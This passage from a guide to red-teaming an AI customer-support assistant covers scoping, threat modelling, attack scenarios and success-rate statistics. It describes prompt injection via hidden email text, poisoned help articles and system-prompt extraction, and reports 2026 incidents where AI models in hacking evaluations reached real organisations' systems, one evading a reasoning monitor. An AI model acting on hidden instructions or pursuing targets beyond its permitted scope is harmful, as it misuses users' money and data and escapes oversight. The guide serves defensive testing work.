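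### When to stop and whom to call

In Step 5 of the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide, the team prepares for problems by agreeing on the damage it expects, the criteria for stopping or continuing, and the procedure for restoring the system. An organisation can use its existing procedure for security incidents if it has one. The team also has to prepare for a real attack during the exercise. If the staff who watch for intruders have agreed to ignore alerts for three weeks, they may ignore a genuine one. Testers should therefore give them the addresses and accounts that the test traffic will come from and ask them to treat everything else as usual.

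The team must report an urgent and critical vulnerability to the relevant people immediately, before writing the report, because others may already be able to exploit it. For example, the testers might find on the staging copy that the refund tool accepts requests from anyone on the internet, when the retailer has been using the same tool, without the assistant, for a year. Waiting for the end of the 15 days would leave the company exposed for no benefit. The rules of engagement should give the names and telephone numbers of the person to call and a deputy, and state who decides whether testing continues while engineers deal with the problem.

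### When the model belongs to another company

A client can authorise attacks only on what it controls. The retailer can permit tests of its prompt, policy documents, refund tool and permissions, but not of the provider's servers or the service it shares with other customers.

The provider's terms determine the remaining rules, and they can both encourage and restrict testing. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers red-team their own applications. But OpenAI's *Usage Policies* warn that anyone who breaks or circumvents the company's rules and safeguards may lose access, and to the provider, a tester's attempts to manipulate a model can look much like an attacker's. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes the same tension, noting that usage policies generally prohibit inputs that draw out a range of undesirable outputs, including some legal ones.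 It argues that limits on outside research can protect companies from bad publicity to the public's detriment.

Some providers' terms now address security testing directly. Anthropic's usage policy does not prohibit lawful security research on systems that the researcher owns, operates or has the owner's authorisation to test. Users whose work would trigger Anthropic's automatic cyber safeguards can apply for adjusted access. Similarly, the conditions for the testing product described in OpenAI's *Red teaming* limit users to code and other assets that they own or have express authorisation to test.

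Such terms probably allow testers to send the assistant hostile emails, since the retailer operates the application. The retailer should still confirm this before starting 15 days of work, because if the provider suspended the account during the exercise, the retailer might lose its other AI services as well. It should describe the planned tests to the provider, ask for a written answer, and use a separate access key for the test traffic. Testers also have to respect the limits on the number of requests and, as the Japan AI Safety Institute advises, avoid attacks that would overload a commercial service.

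The provider has no reason to object to tests that bypass the model, such as sending an oversized request straight to the refund tool. If the testers find a weakness in the provider's service, they should report it through the provider's own channel. For security issues in OpenAI's interface, that channel is a disclosure programme mentioned in OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*.

### The scope on one page

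The retailer's scope, which is invented like the retailer, looks like this.

| Item | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to put the assistant into service with its refund tool switched on |
| Owner of the result | The head of customer service, who makes this decision and answers for the fixes |
| In scope | Email intake, system prompt, retrieval of the refund policy, customer lookup, refund tool and its permissions, connection to the model's provider |
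| Out of scope | The provider's own systems and the payment company (no authority to test them); deceiving employees (a separate exercise) |
| Access | Testers can read the system prompt and tool definitions, but not the model's weights |
| Environment | A staging copy with a dummy payment system; outgoing email reaches test addresses only |
| Data | Synthetic customer records |
| Time | 15 working days; the same contract covers a retest |
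| People | Outside testers, the engineer who built the refund tool, and someone from accounts |
| Versions | The team records all versions at the start and logs every later change |
| Successful attack | The dummy system pays a refund to which the test customer was not entitled, or a reply reveals another customer's data |
| Stop at once if | Real money moves, real customer data appears, or a test reaches any system not on the list |
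| Critical weakness | Testers telephone the security contact immediately, before writing anything up |
| Authorisation | Names, signatures and dates, with the provider's written answer attached |

A one-page scope document is far shorter than the 10 to 20 pages devansh recommends. The system diagram, test accounts, contact list and other details still have to be recorded, but they can go in attachments. The head of customer service, who owns the scope, will read one page but probably not twenty, and agreeing to a scope without reading it means little.

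### How scoping fails

The most common shortcut is to test only the chat window. The assistant has no chat window, but its developers have a console where they can type messages to the model, and testers in a hurry will ask to use it. Text typed into the console skips the software that receives emails and converts them for the model. That software determines whether hidden text in an email reaches the model, so console tests could miss a refund attack that would work by email, or report one that wouldn't. devansh describes similar gaps, such as testing a model without the document store it draws on, or testing single messages when an attacker would use ten to gradually weaken the system's resistance.

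A second problem is that the system changes during the work. If an engineer rewords the system prompt in the second week, the earlier and later results apply to different versions of the assistant, and the report may not accurately describe either one. The cleanest remedy is to freeze the system for 15 days, but the provider may update the model on its own schedule. In its scope, the retailer therefore asks for a log of changes, and the testers can repeat a few early tests at the end to check whether the system's behavior has changed.

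Often, nobody is also made responsible for acting on the results. The security department commissions the assessment, the product team first hears of it when the report arrives, and each assumes that the other will pay for the repairs. The Japan AI Safety Institute makes the system's manager responsible for the improvement plan and wants the exercise to run under an executive's authority. In the retailer's scope, one named person decides whether to launch and is responsible for the fixes, so a finding is less likely to be neglected because each department left it to the other.

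### When the test environment is not isolated

Several AI companies learned in 2026 that a test environment could be less isolated than they had believed. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of one and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own runs and reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

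The models were doing hacking exercises against fictional targets, in environments built by an outside partner. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access, and neither company knew. Nobody had set limits on where the models could look, and a later assessment by Anthropic confirms that none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

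Anthropic moved quickly once it began its review on Thursday 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, identified the three incidents on Friday, and notified its partner and the affected organisations on Monday. The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them. The complaint looks fair, especially since the first review missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found these in August, and they revealed a fourth incident, from January.

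In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It now says that the models were too ready to conclude that real systems were simulated, and reckless in pursuing their task, though it still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. One of the models stopped when it realised that its target was real. But when researchers reran it from earlier points in the same episode, it usually carried on with the attack, so the stop may have been luck. Testers therefore cannot rely on a model to notice when a target is real.

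The changes came at the end of August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to several more:

- By default, the environment has no internet access, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
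- Every prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.
- Testers confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that meets a dead end tends to look elsewhere.
- A monitor that knows the scope watches each run as it happens, ends it if the model goes out of bounds, and alerts a person.

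These measures are sensible, but the evidence for them still comes mostly from the company itself. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. However, a separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the most worrying incident, because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. METR has agreed to investigate independently. Isolation is also not always possible. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that one of the same models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. In such a test, the written scope and the live monitor are the only safeguards.

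The retailer has less at stake, but it relies on the same kind of assurance when an engineer says the staging copy cannot move real money. Before the first attack, someone should issue a small refund on the staging copy and confirm that it does not appear in the live payment system. They should also check that a reply to an outside address never arrives. If the testers plan to use an AI agent to generate attacks, its instructions should list the permitted targets, and its network should block everything else.

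## Mapping the system and choosing what to test

The retailer's scope lists what testers may attack, but not which attacks to try. To choose the attacks, the team lists the system's components, diagrams how data moves between them, and marks each point where material from a less trusted source reaches a more trusted component. It then lists the threats at those points, picks the ones worth testing, and gives each test a success condition. Teams are often tempted to start with the list of threats because ready-made lists are easy to download.

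### The inventory

In the invented support assistant, software receives each email and converts it to plain text. The provider's model gets this text together with the system prompt, the customer's record and passages from the help articles, where the retailer keeps its refund policy. The model's output goes to the outgoing mail server or the refund tool. For every part, the inventory should give the version, who runs it, who can change it and what it has permission to do.

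One system may contain several language models, for example one that writes search queries, another that writes answers and a third that checks the answers. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises testers to list each model separately and to use a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, if the company has one. An AI bill of materials also lists models and training data.

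Such lists save time, but they reveal less about security than their length suggests. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee et al., 2025) describes three pilots at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. In the first, Smurf, the team designed an AI bill of materials with ten categories, from training data to ethical considerations. A complete form did not mean that anyone understood the model's security. Many entries repeated claims by the model's publisher that nobody could verify, and filling in the form by hand was too much work for many models.

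In the second pilot, OPAL, the team tried the form on the laboratory's own AI platform and filled it in for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that Meta had not published. The team concluded that each question should address a specific threat, as a question about file hashes addresses the threat of a tampered model. Each should also come with a reason for asking, an example of a good answer and an action for the reviewer. The team also wanted separate questions for the developers of a model and the companies that deploy it. Their most important conclusion was that a list of components cannot show how the components interact to create a vulnerability. For example, an inventory of the support assistant would list the email software and the refund tool but would not show how they interact.

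The third pilot, AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), replaced most of the form-filling with automated checks. It has 41 fields tied to known threats. In a demonstration on a compressed copy of GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model, the scanner blocked a file in a format that can run hidden code when loaded. It also rejected a file of model weights in which the researchers had changed one byte. A bill of materials could have recorded the file format and hash, but the scan showed that the loader refused the bad files.

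The evidence from AIRS is uneven. On 30 samples, a probe for contaminated training data caught half of the contaminated cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It scored 27% in the control condition, where it should have scored about 5% because there was nothing to find, so the result is too noisy to rely on. Nathanson and colleagues treat the probes as a way to decide what to examine further. They did not measure whether assessors find more weaknesses with AIRS than with a plain list. AIRS also covers only the model's own files, not tools, document retrieval or agents.

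The retailer could hardly use AIRS, because it rents its model over the internet and cannot hash the weights. But it can apply the same principle by attaching a threat and a check to each line of its inventory. For example, "Refund tool, limit 200 euros" becomes "The model might request more than 200 euros; send a request for 201 euros straight to the tool and see whether it pays."

### Data flows and trust boundaries

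A trust boundary is a point where data or a request passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. The easiest way to find the assistant's boundaries is to follow one email. A stranger controls its text and may also have forged its sender address. If the assistant looks up the customer record by address alone, a stranger could use a forged address to get somebody else's record without having to fool the model. Staff write the help articles, so the next boundary is between the people who can edit an article and the customers who rely on it.

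OWASP's AI Exchange tells testers to list every external input, including retrieved documents and the output of tools. Tool output is easy to forget. A customer record returned by a tool looks like internal data, but the customer typed in the name and delivery address and could have typed an instruction there.

Respan, a software company, points out that retrieved documents and tool outputs reach the model in the same stream as the system prompt. The diagram should therefore give the model's output the trust level of the least trusted text in its input. The arrow from the model to the refund tool deserves no more trust than an email from a stranger, even though the model and the tool are both part of the retailer's own application.

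In STRIDE-AI, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz have auditors tag "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on the data-flow diagram. They don't define the term, but it presumably means boundaries that hold only some of the time, such as a model's tendency to ignore instructions in an email. The tag could usefully remind testers to repeat their attacks there, but someone who reads the diagram later might mistake that tendency for a control. It would be safer to draw boundaries enforced by ordinary code as solid lines and those that depend on the model's behaviour as dotted lines. If the path from a stranger's email to a payment crosses only dotted lines, the team should test that path first.

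### STRIDE-AI's six threats

After marking the boundaries, the auditor checks each one against a list of threats. STRIDE-AI adapts the original six STRIDE categories more loosely than it appears to.

| Original threat | STRIDE-AI's version | Fit with the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: pretending to be someone else | A fake model service that collects users' prompts | Poor: leaves out the forged sender address |
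| Tampering: changing something without permission | Poisoned training data or a poisoned model | Poor: leaves out an edited help article |
| Repudiation: denying an action that nobody can prove | Losing the ability to trace an output to its source | Good: staff need to know which email caused a refund |
| Information disclosure | Reconstructing training data by querying the model | Poor: leaves out a record fetched from the live database |
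| Denial of service | Exhausting computing resources | Good: the retailer pays for each request |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining rights one should not have | Getting around the model's safety rules | Poor, for the reasons below |

The main problem is that STRIDE-AI replaces each broad category with one kind of attack, usually an attack on the model. An auditor using the original categories would ask who could read another customer's data, whereas one using the adapted version would ask whether someone could extract data that the model memorised in training. That is a reasonable concern for a model trained on medical records (the paper's example), but the retailer's provider did not train its model on the retailer's customer data.

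Elevation of privilege is the threat category that fits AI systems least well. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz argue that bypassing safety guardrails is a form of privilege escalation, and give the example of prompts that make a model produce content its safety training forbids. But a user who gets the support assistant to swear has gained no new privileges. The analogy is stronger when the refusal protects something valuable, such as dangerous technical knowledge, because the refusal then works somewhat like an access control.

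The hidden refund instruction is elevation of privilege in the original sense, because it lets a stranger use a payment tool that only the retailer should control. But it may not break any safety rule, because issuing refunds is the assistant's job. The paper's case study labels the attack it found, an instruction hidden in an email, as "Alignment Bypass". A team that took this label literally might ask the provider for a better-behaved model, but a check in the refund tool is the more reliable fix.

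The adapted examples are still worth reading because someone used to ordinary software might not think of poisoned training data. They work best as additions to the original six categories.

### Catalogues of attacks

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups attack techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, and includes case studies and countermeasures. In *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), the consultancy Thoughtworks recommends the catalogue as a shared vocabulary for threat modelling and warns that without one, teams often overlook risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise.

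ATLAS can also help a team choose which attacks to test. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), each technique now carries a grade for the evidence behind it. A grade of "feasible" means someone has made the technique work in a research or academic setting, so a team short of time could reasonably test it after techniques that attackers already use. In its investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks to ATLAS techniques and drew them in the order they happen, which revealed "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. The retailer can do the same on paper. Every route to a wrongful refund passes through a request to the refund tool, so one check there would block the most attacks.

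The other common starting point is the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a ranked list of risks for applications built on language models. According to SC Media, a security news site, the top five are, in order, prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and data and model poisoning. The remaining five, also in order, are unbounded consumption (running up costs), misinformation, hidden context exposure (which includes leaks of the system prompt), weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the lists of numbers that search systems use to compare texts), and improper output handling. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) says the new edition has more cross-references to ATLAS and other frameworks, so a team can start from either ATLAS or the Top 10.

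This edition is also the first for which OWASP compared its experts' votes with a large set of incident records. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that the project collected 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The two sources did not always agree. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that prompt injection kept first place although relatively few recorded incidents involved it. Misinformation is seventh, but Invicti, another security company, reports that the incident records placed it far higher than the vote did. Incident records are also incomplete, since a refund triggered by a hidden instruction may look like any other refund and never be recorded as an incident.

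Testers have to turn the entries in either catalogue into specific tests. For prompt injection, they need to decide where the text enters, what it should make the system do, and how to tell whether that happened. A ranking across thousands of applications is also a weak guide to the risks in any one of them. Improper output handling, where software acts on a model's output without checking it, comes last on OWASP's list, but it could be the retailer's most expensive problem because the output can be a payment.

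The size of ATLAS is another obstacle. MITRE (2026) reports that one project helped to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. EC-Council, a training organisation, puts the total at 170, probably counting sub-techniques. To cover them all in 15 working days, the testers would have to get through more than eleven a day, many of them irrelevant to an assistant that answers email. A catalogue of attacks on AI also would not prompt the testers to check whether the assistant refunds the same order twice, which is an ordinary mistake in business logic.

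### From concerns to scenarios

In steps 6 and 7 of its guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute explains how to derive specific tests from a diagram and a catalogue. Step 6 combines how the system is built, how people use it, what information needs protection, and which safety concerns apply.

People with different expertise contribute in turn. The attack planner points to a weak point on the diagram, outlines an attack and suggests what could result. Data scientists and the IT and security departments then estimate how feasible the attack is and how it would affect the system. The owner, domain experts and risk managers consider the harm to the business. The group also describes likely attackers and victims. The retailer's attackers might include a stranger, a customer who has noticed that small refunds go through easily, and an employee who can edit help articles.

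The safety concerns are toxic output, misinformation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness. The team decides how much each one matters for its system, then marks which concerns each scenario covers. If a concern lacks coverage, the team revises the scenarios. For the retailer, this might raise the question of whether the assistant refuses refunds more often to people writing in a second language. The question is worth answering, but the problem can occur without an attacker, so it probably doesn't belong in 15 days of security testing. The retailer should record the question and pass it to someone else to investigate.

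Step 7 turns each risk scenario into one or more attack scenarios. The institute divides an attack into three parts: getting hostile input to the model, getting harmful output from it, and getting that output past any later checks. For the refund, testers find out whether hidden text survives the conversion to plain text, whether it makes the model request a refund, and whether the refund tool pays. If the attack fails, they know what stopped it, which matters a lot when the reason is luck. For example, if it failed only because the email converter happened to drop white text on a white background, it may work after the next update.

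Testers then rank the attack scenarios based on the time and money available and check them for legal, ethical and social problems. If they decide not to run a high-risk scenario, they still include it in the report.

The reasons for dropping a scenario can be unclear. The institute's team left out the scenario of people reading documents without permission, which it rated low in feasibility and high in impact. That combination is a medium risk in the institute's sample matrix, and a note in the example appears to say that medium risks qualify for testing. The team explained the low feasibility by saying that the environment did not manage access rights at all, which would mean there was nothing to bypass. If so, "does not apply yet" would have been a better entry than "unlikely", because a reader would know to reconsider the scenario once the company introduces access rights.

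### Five scenarios for the support assistant

The retailer's scope already defines success for wrongful refunds and leaked customer data. The other three scenarios below need their own success conditions, and the head of customer service should agree to them before testing starts.

| Risk scenario | Route | The attack succeeds if | Nearest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund goes to the wrong person | Hidden instruction in an email | The dummy payment system records a refund to someone not entitled to it, and the same email without the hidden text produces none | Prompt injection |
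| Another customer's record leaks | Forged sender address, or an email asking about someone else | A reply to the tester contains a marker planted in another synthetic customer's record | Sensitive information disclosure |
| The system prompt gets out | Direct or disguised requests for it | A reply contains a marker planted in the prompt, or a rule that the owner has listed as confidential | Hidden context exposure |
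| A poisoned help article changes the answers | An edit made from an ordinary staff account | The assistant gives the false rule in reply to an ordinary question that it answered correctly before the edit | Data and model poisoning |
| Requests exhaust the budget | Long or numerous emails from one sender | One sender uses up the daily allowance, or spending continues beyond it | Unbounded consumption |

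The refund condition depends on the payment record because a model's own account of what it did is poor evidence. In the STRIDE-AI case study, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz counted an attack as successful if the chatbot strayed from its task, disclosed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. In their sample output, the chatbot says it has made an angry customer an administrator, then prints a list of users and passwords. But they describe no tool that would let the chatbot change anyone's rights, and they report no check that it had done so. The chatbot may have made this up. It still followed the attacker's instructions, which is worth recording, but the output alone doesn't show whether the attacker gained anything.

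For the leak, testers should also record whether another customer's details reached the model, even if the reply leaves them out. OWASP's AI Exchange counts a retrieval test as failed if the system returns forbidden passages, whether or not the model uses them. At the retailer, any details that reached the model would also have gone to the model's provider.

Testers will probably extract the system prompt. Promptfoo, which makes testing software, summarises a preprint in which researchers got 1,064 of 1,200 deployed applications to reveal prompt content. Another success would teach the retailer little, so the owner should decide in advance which parts of the prompt would do damage if they became public, such as a rule about which refunds escape review. The planted marker is needed to show that the extracted text is real, because a model can invent a convincing system prompt.

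The poisoned article has to go through the same publishing and indexing process as a real one, and testers should confirm that the search returns it before they judge the model's answer. Otherwise, the model may answer correctly only because it never received the article. The AI Exchange also recommends planting payloads in documents that are unlikely to rank first, since search systems sometimes return unexpected passages.

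The budget scenario needs care because the provider won't want a flood of requests. The retailer can set a very small allowance on the separate access key for test traffic, so that a few long emails are enough to use it up. The condition has two halves because a spending limit protects the retailer from a large bill but lets a single sender exhaust the budget and leave every other customer without a reply.

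## Testing and recording evidence

The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends attacking the model on its own before testing full scenarios. The retailer's testers would therefore do this before they start on the five scenarios and send any hostile emails. Scenarios often share a first step, such as getting the model to disregard its system prompt, and it is inefficient to work this out again for each one.

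### From single prompts to the whole system

Step 8 of the institute's guide has three parts. In step 8-1, testers try a large number of known attack prompts on the model, whatever the scenario. They gather these prompts from research papers, blogs and the databases of testing tools. Nobody can try every variation, so they may sample from each category. The results give them a shortlist of techniques that seem to work on this model.

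In step 8-2, the testers work backwards from the harm. A wrongful refund needs a valid request to the refund tool, so they ask what the model would have to output, and then what kind of email might lead it to produce that output. They write this up as a procedure that someone else could repeat, including any steps other than sending text, such as editing a help article. In step 8-3, they run the procedures against the complete system and check whether the harmful output does any damage there.

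The institute warns that the automated scans in step 8-1 report many false successes, and wants experts to check them by hand. The scans can also miss attacks, because a technique that fails on the bare model may work on the assistant, where the same text arrives next to a customer's record and the refund policy and looks like part of its task. Testers should therefore use step 8-1 to decide what to try first, without ruling anything out. Its results also can't count as findings about the assistant, because none of the prompts went through the email software.

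During step 8-3, testers adjust their prompts as they see the results. The institute also advises them to repeat the same input, because an attack may succeed only after several attempts. While a tester is still improving an attack, the share of successful attempts depends on how quickly the tester learns. To measure how often the attack works, the tester has to repeat it unchanged and count the successes.

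The retailer's testers explore first, then do 60 counted runs of each of the five scenarios, 300 in all. (The retailer and these numbers are invented.) They do every counted run on the staging copy of the full system. They also send control emails, such as the same complaint without the hidden text, which don't count toward the 300. The controls need repeating too, since the assistant might occasionally issue an undeserved refund without any attack.

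Testers should run the poisoned help article scenario late, because its false refund rule could affect the results of the other tests. They should run the budget scenario last, because it uses up the allowance that the others need.

### The record of a run

For step 9, record-keeping, the institute advises testers to save every log their automated tools can produce. For manual testing, it suggests taking screenshots of successful attacks and using a proxy, which is a program that copies everything passing along a connection.

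The testers need to copy traffic at two points, because a proxy between the tester and the mail server would copy only the emails and replies. A second proxy, between the retailer's application and the model's provider, would copy the full text that the model received, including the system prompt, the customer's record and the retrieved passages.

Screenshots can help convince an executive, but nobody can search them, and they rarely show what the tools did. Failed runs need the same full record as successful ones, because calculating the attack success rate requires counting them and some may be successes that the judge missed.

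| Record | For the support assistant | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model, system prompt, email software, refund tool and help articles | Nobody knows which system the result describes |
| Settings | Temperature (how much randomness the model uses), length limits, active filters | A change of settings looks like a change in security |
| Full input | The raw email and the complete text sent to the model | Nobody can tell whether the hidden text reached the model |
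| Full output | Everything the model produced, including text that a filter blocked | A blocked attack looks like a refusal by the model |
| Tool calls | Every request to the refund tool, its answer, and the entry in the dummy payment system | A promised refund looks like a paid one |
| Time | Start and end, with the time zone | Nobody can match the run to an alert or a model update |
| Judge's decision | The verdict, the reason, and the name or version of the judge | Nobody can check the verdict or apply a better judge later |

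Each record also needs a run number, the scenario and the account used.

Incomplete records are hard to repair afterwards. *Comparison requires valid measurement* relied on its own experiments because the logged data from earlier work was not detailed enough to reanalyse. It also found that published studies often defined the attack success rate ambiguously and left its calculation out of the accompanying code.

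### What 60 runs can show

An attack that succeeds in 6 of 60 runs has a measured attack success rate of 10%, but another 60 runs would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one. If testers calculated such intervals for many experiments, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The Wilson interval is a good choice for small numbers of runs. With *p* as the measured rate, *n* as the number of runs and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

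(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 6 successes in 60 runs, the middle of the interval is (0.1 + 0.032)/1.064, or 12.4%, and the ends are 7.7 percentage points either side. The true rate is plausibly between 4.7% and 20.1%. A report that gives only "10%" omits this range, whose upper end is about four times its lower end. The simpler textbook interval, *p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), fails when there are no successes, because it runs from 0% to 0%, as if the attack could never work.

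An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. It has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts.

Their experiment shows how much testers can miss by trying a request only once. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, without disguising them. When the model answered each request once, one of their judges, another language model, found no harmful answers. When it answered each request 100 times, the same judge found at least one harmful answer for 25 of the 50. The true figure may be lower, because nobody had checked the judge against human labels, and judging 100 answers per request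 gave it more chances to label a harmless answer harmful. Even so, a single refusal is poor evidence that a model will keep refusing.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the success rate *p* of an attack that never succeeded in testing. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 4.9% for 60 runs. If the true rate were higher, 60 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

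| Runs without a success | Upper bound on the true rate | Chance that this many runs would reveal a 1% weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 45% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 95% |

(The Wilson interval for no successes in 60 runs has a higher upper end, 6.0%, because it divides the 5% risk of error between its two ends. A report should state which method it uses.)

Sixty runs are enough to reveal most weaknesses that work at least one time in 20, but they would miss a weakness that works one time in 100 more often than not. They also cannot show that an easily repeated attack is harmless. If the attack's true success rate were just under 4.9%, a stranger who sent 100 emails would almost certainly get at least one refund. To rule that out, the retailer should rely on a check in the refund tool's code.

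Each scenario has only 60 runs, so even if none of the 300 succeeded, the pooled bound of 1% would not apply to each scenario individually. The retailer could use all 300 runs on refunds, but would then have no results for the other four scenarios. Sixty runs each is a reasonable compromise for a first assessment.

### When attempts are not independent

These formulas assume that every run has the same chance of success, whatever happened in the others. If the assistant's settings remove all randomness, testers learn no more from 60 identical emails than from one. For attacks that rely on many attempts, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts as a quick check. The ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the paper's main experiments. A low ratio is only a warning, because an assistant that uses standard replies will repeat itself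 even if its decisions vary.

The budget scenario probably has this problem. If ordinary code enforces the spending limit, it should respond to the same emails the same way every time, so the testers should vary the length, number and timing of the emails across the 60 runs. The 4.9% bound would then apply only to the mix of emails they chose, and an attacker may send a different mix.

Earlier runs can also change the system. After one wrongful refund, the dummy payment system may reject a second one for the same order, and the remaining 59 runs would then fail for a reason unrelated to the attack. The testers should restore the synthetic customer's record before each run.

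Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula predicts. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an AI attacker that refines its attacks over several rounds. In a simulated customer-management setting, it succeeded in about 37% of cases in the first round, over 85% within three rounds and nearly all after ten. Three independent attempts at 37% would have given 75% at most. For the retailer, 60 clean runs of a first-draft attack are therefore weak evidence about what an attacker who keeps refining it could do.

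### Strong and weak attacks in one average

Suppose the 60 runs of a scenario consist of six wordings with ten runs each, and one wording succeeds six times while the other five never do. The average success rate is 10%, but the successful wording has a measured rate of 60%, and an attacker who finds it will keep using it. If its true rate is also 60%, the attacker has a 94% chance of succeeding within three emails, compared with the 27% calculated from the average.

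The average also depends on how many weak attacks the testers include. Adding another six wordings that never work would halve it without making the assistant any safer. Testers should report the rate for each wording, starting with the most successful. Since the best of six may have succeeded partly by luck, they should run it again and use only the new runs to estimate its rate. Even with only ten runs, the Wilson interval for that wording is 31% to 83%, well above the average.

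*Comparison requires valid measurement* shows that equal averages can also hide different risks. The researchers sent harmful requests to Llama 2 models under different settings. The average success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none, and 49 attempts were often enough for at least one to succeed.

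Giving attacks different numbers of attempts can also distort comparisons between them. The same paper criticises an earlier study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study had allowed its own method 392 responses per request and the rival only one.

### Testing by hand, by tool and by agent

Automated tools send prepared attacks from a database. They are quick and repeatable, but the Japan AI Safety Institute says they struggle with anything outside the database and do not adapt to the system. Skilled people can react to what they see, as a real attacker would, but the results depend heavily on the individual tester. An AI agent given a goal can write its own attacks and sometimes finds routes that experts would not have considered, but someone who understands agents has to instruct and tune it. The institute recommends combining these methods because automated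 attack tools alone evaluate only the risk from the prompt.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) covers 214,271 attempts on a hacking-challenge platform run by Dreadnode, a security company. Automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. This gap is weak evidence that automation would help any particular tester, because only 5.2% of the attacks used automation and nobody assigned people to a method at random. The people who automated may have been more skilled, or may have written a script only after finding something that worked by hand.

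Dreadnode has since tested an agent that runs most of the process. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe how an operator stated goals in plain language and the agent chose the attacks, wrote the code, ran it and sorted the results. In about three hours, it carried out 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout, with a reported success rate of 85%. This speed makes broad testing practical for teams that could not write so many attacks themselves.

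The 85% success rate is much less convincing. It matches the 573 "findings" from the 674 attacks, but the same results table classes only 401 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, meaning that the model complied with the harmful request. It classes another 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals, so at least 152 of the findings must be refusals. The platform also rated exactly 152 findings as low severity. The 85% probably includes attacks that the model refused, in which case 60% would be a better headline figure.

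Even the 60% figure is not the chance that a single prompt works, because the 674 attacks used 7,727 trials, or more than 11 each on average. The attacks also shared 68 goals, so a Wilson interval that treated them as 674 independent runs would be too narrow. Kimi K2 acted as both attacker and judge.

The test covered a narrow part of the work. Its goals concerned harmful content and bias, and its target was a model without an email inbox or a payment tool. At the retailer, this would correspond to step 8-1. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025 and that the result is limited evidence about the strongest current systems. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that a comprehensive assessment would take days. They also acknowledge that they have not formally compared the agent's choices with an expert's,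 so their claim to have reduced weeks of work to hours has no measured baseline.

The agent also sometimes refused to write attacks because its own model treated the operator's goal as harmful, Dheekonda told Help Net Security. If the agent skips the most sensitive goals and the report counts them as failed attacks, the success rate falls and the system can look safer than it is. Testers should record these cases as "not run" and test those goals another way.

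For the support assistant, a tool can do the broad scan in step 8-1 and send the 300 counted emails. People should design the attacks for the five scenarios, because these depend on details such as how the email converter handles hidden text. An agent could then suggest more wordings. Dheekonda himself says that skilled people are still better at combining exploits in new ways and at attacks that depend heavily on context.

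### When to stop

For the counted runs, the testers stop when they reach the number set in advance. Stopping at the first success would make the rate misleading, because a success on the third run would give 33% even if the next 57 would have failed. If they only want to show that an attack is possible, they can stop early, but they should then report a single success without a rate. They may also stop if an attack succeeds ten times out of ten, since the Wilson interval then starts at 72%, which is high enough to settle any decision about refunds. However, the full 60 runs would give the retest a better baseline.

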